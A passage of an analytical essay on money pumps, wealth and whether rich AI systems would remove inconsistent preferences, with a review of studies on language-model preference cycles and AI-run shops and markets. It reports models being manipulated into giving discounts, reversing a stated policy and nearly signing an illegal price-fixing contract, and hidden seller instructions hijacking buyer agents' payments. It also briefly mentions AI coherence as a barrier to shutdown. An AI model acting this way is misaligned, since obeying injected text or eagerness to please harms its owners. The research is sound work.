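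If a money pump shows irrationality because it costs the agent money, the verdict on a rich agent depends on its utility curve. Losing $25 hardly matters to a billionaire with logarithmic utility. But Christensen's version of the Dutch book argument begins with what he calls *simple agents*, who value only money and value each dollar equally, so the same loss matters just as much to them however rich they are.

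Many real billionaires would not care about $25. An agent that ignores any difference of less than $1,000 regards "A less $25" as no worse than A, so it breaks none of Gustafsson's principles by paying. The agency could instead charge $1,000, or ask the agent to accept a 2.5% chance of losing $1,000. Gustafsson suggests probabilistic charges like this for agents that care only about things that come in whole units.

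The agency could also collect $25 forty times. The agent minds losing $1,000 but doesn't mind any single $25 payment. For this agent, Tenenbaum seems right that only repetition is a problem.

### An agent with no further use for money

A professor with no use for more money always chooses the higher rank, so the dean has no cycle to exploit. The apartment case is different because all the apartments have the same rent. A satiated agent can have the tenant's cyclic preferences and accept all three swaps, even if the agency charges $1 billion for the last one. But this agent doesn't care about the money, so "A less $1 billion" is not a souring of A for it. The agent has done nothing irrational by Gustafsson's standard or on the cost reading.

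Few agents could be satiated at every level of wealth. Suppose this agent has $6 billion and no use for anything above $1 billion. A fixed charge of $60 per cycle would use up the other $5 billion in about 83 million cycles, and a charge of 1% of its wealth would do so in 179. After that, every payment would leave the agent worse off by its own preferences. If it expected the cycles to continue that long, it would already want to keep its surplus to protect the billion it can use, so it would not be fully satiated.

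To pump an agent that has no use for money, the agency must take something other than money. Thoma's suggestions include the time and effort of going back to sign a new agreement, and the embarrassment of changing one's mind again. If the agent would rather lose an hour and live in A than keep the hour and live in C, then "A less an hour" is a souring that the agency can use. The agency could also give the agent an identical apartment with a commute one minute longer. It could repeat this only until the commute was so long that the agent no longer preferred the apartment to C.

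An agency gains nothing when a client spends an hour in its waiting room, so exploiters have less reason to build pumps that waste an agent's time. But that matters only for predicting whether such pumps will occur, and Mr Whippee wasn't trying to profit from Jones either.

An agent that cared only about which of three fixed options it had couldn't be charged anything it cared about. Gustafsson's principle that every preference has some margin rules out such an agent. Without that principle, the money-pump argument doesn't apply to the agent, whether it is rich or poor.

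Money can also be the smallest part of the loss. Thoma discusses Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,000 settings that range from no pain to excruciating pain. Each week he can go up one setting for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always accepts. At the top, he gladly gives back the whole fortune and another $25 to return to the lowest setting. He ends up $25 poorer and has spent 19 years with the device turned up, presumably in pain for much of that time. Someone with $6 billion might well refuse the first $10,000, in which case wealth would prevent the cycle, not just make it affordable.

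### An agent with plenty of money and little time

Suppose an agent with $6 billion still values money but has only ten free hours a week, and each round with the agency takes $25 and an hour. After ten rounds it has lost $250, a negligible amount to it, and all its free time for the week. A tenant with $6,000 and ten free hours loses the same ten hours. Measured in hours, this is fixed-sum extraction, but the agent's free time doesn't grow with its wealth.

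The charge in dollars rises steeply with wealth. If an agent has logarithmic utility and an hour is worth the same utility to it at every level of wealth, then its dollar value for an hour is proportional to its wealth. An agent that would pay $20 to save an hour when it had $6,000 would pay $20 million when it had $6 billion. As with the coffee drinker's lump of sugar, the price of a substitute caps the charge. If an assistant can visit the agency for $50, the agent loses only $50 and keeps the hour. But an assistant can't, on the agent's behalf, get used to a new home or decide whether to move.

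Being short of time also limits how much the agency can take in each round. If the agent would rather live in C than give up an hour, the agency has to ask for less, perhaps ten minutes, but 60 rounds still take up the agent's whole week.

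## Do wealthy AI systems have more or less reason to remove their inconsistencies?

Some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to end up acting as expected-utility maximizers, which assign a value to each outcome, average those values weighted by probability, and pick the action with the highest average. *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, an essay that disputes this forecast, summarizes the usual argument for it. The argument is that agents without coherent preferences are vulnerable to choosing strategies that are worse, by their own standards, than others available to them. A superintelligent agent is unlikely to do that, so its preferences will be at least roughly coherent.

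Wealth affects the second step. Someone who could lose half their savings has an obvious reason to make their preferences consistent, but it is less clear that a system with $6 billion would do so to avoid losing $60 a cycle.

### Four conditions for change

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, makes the weaker claim that exploitability creates some pressure towards coherence, but that this pressure may often be too small to matter. The pressure can change an agent without outside help only if the agent can detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, faces a realistic chance of a loss large enough to make the problem a priority, and responds to that prospect by becoming more coherent.

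A rich system can buy computing power and engineers' time to look for cycles in its preferences, so wealth makes them easier to find. Whether the losses from these cycles are large enough to make removing them a priority depends on how the losses grow with wealth.

The last condition accounts for the possibility that an agent will decide its loss is acceptable. The professor thinks it is bad to end up with the same contract and $60 less. But he thought each of the three swaps that led there was worth paying for, so he could equally conclude that losing $60 is fine.

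An inconsistency can spread to everything the agent values. Suppose the agent will buy or sell an apple for $1, and will also buy or sell one for $2. By buying at one price and selling at the other, it can reach any sum of money through trades it finds acceptable. If that makes it implicitly indifferent between all sums, it has no more reason to become consistent than to become less consistent.

Thoma's account of the loss suggests that the tenant would naturally revise her ranking of the apartments and keep her wish for more money, because the wish is simpler. AI Impacts similarly expects agents to change no more than they need to. If an agent doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, it will more likely settle on a price of twelve than develop a taste for an elaborate sequence of purchases.

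This puzzle may not matter much for AI systems, because someone else can repair them. AI Impacts notes that similar conditions could hold for a system's creators. A company whose trading software wastes $60 million a year will want to fix it, whether or not the software has any preference about the loss.

### A requirement and a prediction

AI safety researchers predict that sufficiently advanced systems will have certain preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who criticised this forecast in 2023, points out that it goes beyond Gustafsson's conclusion that rationality requires those preferences.

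Thornley also argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. Suppose an agent has no preference between contract A and a year of travel, and still has none when A is reduced by $60. It might swap A for the travel, then swap the travel for the reduced A, and so lose $60. But its preferences don't require those swaps, and it can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this rule never makes it act against a preference. No utility function represents this agent's preferences, because it can't rank some options.

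The rule doesn't help the professor, whose strict preferences form a cycle. But for agents that merely can't rank some options, it is an easy fix that works at any level of wealth and leaves their preferences unchanged.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the forecast, asked Thornley for an example of actual behaviour that is incoherent but leaves the agent no worse off. The essay *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent* gives the example of a scientist who searches for alien life. The possible results range from a Nobel Prize to an invasion, and the scientist has no idea which is more likely. The essay claims that any AI capable of real discoveries must pursue goals like this. But the scientist's preferences need not be incoherent, because someone can consistently prefer searching to not searching while being very unsure what they will find.

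### Who would exploit a superintelligence?

Another objection is that nobody may be able to money-pump a superintelligence. An exploiter needs to know the system's preference cycle and usually needs capital to take a large share of a fortune. A system that is much cleverer than everyone else, or owns most of the world's wealth, may never meet such an exploiter. Making its preferences unexploitable would also mean giving some of them up, which it may not want to do to guard against a threat that never appears.

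One reply is that several superintelligences may exist, each able to exploit the others. A system might also meet exploiters in financial markets, or while bargaining with people before it has much power. It doesn't obviously have to reform all its preferences in either situation, since it could just trade carefully. Defenders of the forecast add that they expect only enough coherence that people couldn't rely on a system's inconsistencies to shut it down.

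A stronger reply is that inconsistency wastes resources even when nobody profits from it. AI Impacts describes a company that cycles through three chief executives with different views. One week it tries to expand into textiles, and the next it tries to cut everything outside its core business. If these reversals waste 1% of the company's budget, it loses $60,000 on a $6 million budget and $60 million on a $6 billion budget. If an AI system kept reversing its plans in the same way, its reason to stop would grow with its resources, however few exploiters there were.

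### When does a repair pay for itself?

Suppose a one-off repair costs $1 million and permanently removes a cycle. (The calculations here are again original.) At a discount rate of 5%, a dollar a year forever is worth $20 today. For an agent that loses a fixed $60,000 a year, the repair is therefore worth $1.2 million, or $200,000 more than it costs, whether the agent has $6 million or $6 billion.

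An agent with less than the break-even wealth of $1.2 million will eventually lose everything. The repair is therefore worth buying for any agent with more than $1 million, since that agent can pay for it and still have money left.

Suppose the agent loses 0.1% of its wealth a year and its wealth is otherwise steady. The present value of all its future losses is about 2% of its current wealth, so the repair pays only if the agent has more than $50 million. If its wealth would otherwise grow by 4% a year, future losses are larger, so their present value rises to about 9% of current wealth and the threshold falls to about $11 million.

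Wealth stays steady in every case in the table. The table also adds a third case, in which an agent with $6 million loses $6,000 a year and the yearly loss grows with the square root of the agent's wealth.

| Yearly loss | Value of removing it with $6 million | Value of removing it with $6 billion | When a $1 million repair pays | When a repair costing 1% of wealth pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $60,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | Whenever the agent can afford it | Below $120 million |
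| Grows with the square root of wealth | $120,000 | $3.8 million | Above about $420 million | Below $24 million |
| 0.1% of wealth | $120,000 | $120 million | Above $50 million | Always |

If removing an inconsistency costs every AI system the same amount, wealthier systems have at least as much reason to remove it as poorer ones. They have more reason if the loss from the inconsistency grows with wealth, and the same reason if the loss is fixed.

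A rich agent may still not make the repair. A company with $6 billion may have a hundred other projects that would each gain it far more than $200,000, and only enough good engineers for ten of them. Assigning engineers to the repair would then cost the company their salaries plus the gains from the other work they could have done. Wealth could therefore stop a fixed loss from becoming a priority, even though the repair would pay for itself.

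The value of a repair also depends on the chance of exploitation. If the chance that anyone will ever exploit the cycle is only one in ten, removing the fixed loss is worth $120,000 on average, so the $1 million repair isn't worth buying at any level of wealth. For the 0.1% loss, the wealth above which the repair is worth buying rises to $500 million. These figures assume that the chance is the same for everyone, but exploiters have more reason to study rich targets.

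### If repairs cost more for larger systems

Let the yearly loss vary as *W*ʰ and the cost of the repair as *W*^ρ. The benefit divided by the cost then varies as

*W*^(*h*−ρ).

A wealthier agent has more reason to remove an inconsistency if the loss it causes rises faster with wealth than the cost of repair (*h* greater than ρ), and less reason if the cost rises faster. In the last column of the table, the cost is proportional to wealth (ρ = 1), so only an agent whose loss is also proportional has as much reason to make the repair when it is rich as when it is poor.

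Removing inconsistencies could take far more work if wealthy systems choose among more kinds of things. An agent may have to check its preference between every pair of options to be sure that its preferences contain no cycles. Ten options make 45 pairs, and 1,000 options make 499,500. If the number of options grew in proportion to wealth and the agent had to check each pair separately, the work would grow roughly with the square of wealth, faster than a loss proportional to wealth. An exploiter has less work to do because it needs to find only one cycle.

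Sometimes a general rule can replace all those checks. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to choose between investment portfolios as if it had a particular attitude to risk, which they specified as a formula. They did this for two attitudes, one almost neutral towards risk and one more cautious, and the model's choices closely matched both.

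They aimed to instill a risk attitude, not to remove preference cycles, but a model that reliably followed such a formula would have no cycles among those portfolios. The training would also cost the same whether the model later managed $6,000 or $6 billion, and the developer could copy the result for every customer. Some repairs may therefore cost no more for wealthy AI systems than for poor ones. A repair that covered everything a system values would be much harder, because nobody has a formula for all those values.

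### When consistency makes decisions worse

Removing an inconsistency can also put an agent at a disadvantage in every later decision. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that agents with limited time and memory often have to choose between consistent methods and methods that lead to better decisions.

Its main example is someone choosing between three automatic cars.

| Car | Price | Safety rating |
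|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

One method is to buy the cheapest automatic car and compare safety only if prices tie. This never produces a cycle, but the buyer ends up with the one-star car to save $800. A better method is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and compare safety instead. But the buyer then switches from safety to price when the price gap is large, much as the professor switches from rank to pay, and so prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

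The paper finds a similar conflict in habits. A shopper might compare two cereals carefully, then keep buying the one they prefer and reconsider only occasionally. If that cereal gets smaller and more expensive, the shopper will buy it out of habit one week, then reconsider and buy the other the next, although nothing changed between the two purchases. A simpler rule, such as always buying the better-quality cereal, avoids this reversal because it ignores price.

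The paper doesn't claim that this trade-off always occurs. Where it does, its cost is likely to grow with wealth. Suppose a simpler, fully consistent investment rule lowers an agent's return by 0.05 percentage points a year. That is $3,000 for an agent with $6 million and $3 million for an agent with $6 billion. If a money pump takes a fixed $60,000 a year, the agent should adopt the simpler rule only if it has less than $120 million. A richer agent does better by tolerating the pump. If the pump instead takes 0.1% of wealth a year, the simpler rule is worth adopting at any level of wealth, unless it lowers the return by more than 0.1 points.

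This is the strongest argument for expecting rich systems to stay inconsistent. It works only if the loss grows more slowly than wealth and fixing the inconsistency makes the system's decisions worse across its whole fortune. A system with plenty of computing power may be able to avoid this trade-off by considering all the relevant information every time, at least for decisions as simple as choosing a car.

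The paper also suggests that more sophisticated minds may be less coherent. Researchers have documented many inconsistencies in people, fewer in other animals (mostly the cleverer ones), and no credible ones in plants. More complex thinkers vary the information and effort they use from one occasion to the next, which gives them more ways to contradict themselves.

### Do language models have cyclic preferences?

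The evidence on AI systems is mixed. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between portfolios that differed in average return and risk. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857 and the other eleven models scored at least 0.957. An earlier test of Meta's Llama models, *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025), found evidence of intransitive choices mainly in one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

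The models in Buchanan and Foster's study did much worse when a third portfolio appeared that was plainly inferior to one of the first two. The third portfolio should not have affected the choice between the first two, but it changed how strongly the models preferred one to the other. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 to 0.920.

The twelve models include five pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The larger models were generally a little better at avoiding cycles, scoring higher in three pairs, the same in one and lower in one. They were generally worse at ignoring irrelevant options, scoring lower in four pairs and about the same in the fifth. This gives some support to the idea that complexity brings new inconsistencies, but five pairs are too few to establish a trend, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

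An exploiter could perhaps use irrelevant options to make money by offering to swap A for B alongside an option that makes B look good, then offering to swap back alongside one that makes A look good, charging a little each time. This would work only when the model was nearly indifferent between A and B, since Buchanan and Foster found that irrelevant options changed the strength of a preference much more than its direction. They didn't test whether anyone could make money this way.

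Their questions gave returns and risks as percentages, without saying how much money was at stake. A model that answers such questions the same way for every client is like the investor in three funds, so an exploiter could take the same share from a client with $6,000 as from one with $6 billion. A person who became a million times richer might start to think about money differently, but the model will keep giving the same answers unless someone tells it the size of the account, and it may do so even then.

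### Shops and markets run by AI

In *Project Vend*, a recent Anthropic test, the AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety company. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. The shop's steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

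The model had been told to avoid such losses. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Even so, the losses weren't clearly the result of a money pump. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made the model too willing to agree to requests. If it valued pleasing customers more than profit, it was partly satisfying its own preferences, though not its owners'.

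The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used newer models and added a second AI agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shops had far fewer loss-making weeks. But the new chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering. This changed the shopkeeper's procedure but didn't remove the model's eagerness to please.

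Staff still found ways to exploit it. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions, about $260 worth, until someone pointed out that US law bans such contracts. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price to profit from the difference. Underpriced gold is closer to proportional extraction than free chips are, because a customer will want as much of the gold as the shop can afford to supply, while few people want a thousand bags of chips.

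Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit the system. *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that the project's machines in offices and newsrooms lost over $1,000. The summary is AI-generated, so the figure is only a rough guide.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors from other AI agents. Some sellers used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this, but hidden instructions often diverted all the payments made by GPT-4o and two smaller models. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones.

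More choice also made the buyers' results worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the total benefit to consumers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. If richer agents receive more offers, they may make more mistakes of this kind. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of buyers, sellers and search results, but not the buyers' wealth.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) did vary budgets. It had nine models negotiate over 50 products, with the buyer's budget ranging from 80% of the wholesale price to 120% of the retail price. For a product that costs $60 wholesale and $100 retail, the budget would range from $48 to $120. Even the largest budget is only 20% above the retail price, so the test covers tight budgets and doesn't show how wealthy agents behave.

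*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varied the stakes instead, by raising the retail price and therefore the profit that a buyer and seller could divide. According to the paper, a rational agent would bargain harder for larger stakes, whereas a habit from training should produce similar percentage shares at any scale. The most capable model's share as a buyer stayed fairly stable, while two smaller models took a larger share when the stakes rose. With a stable share, the amount conceded to the other side grows in proportion to the stakes. Bargaining isn't exploitation, but an agent that treats larger sums this way would probably also lose money in proportion to the stakes in a money pump.

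None of these experiments gave the same agent very different amounts of money and measured how much others could take from it. Researchers could easily test this in simulation by telling a shopkeeping agent that it had $1,000, $1 million or $1 billion, letting it buy inventory to match, and sending in the same customers.
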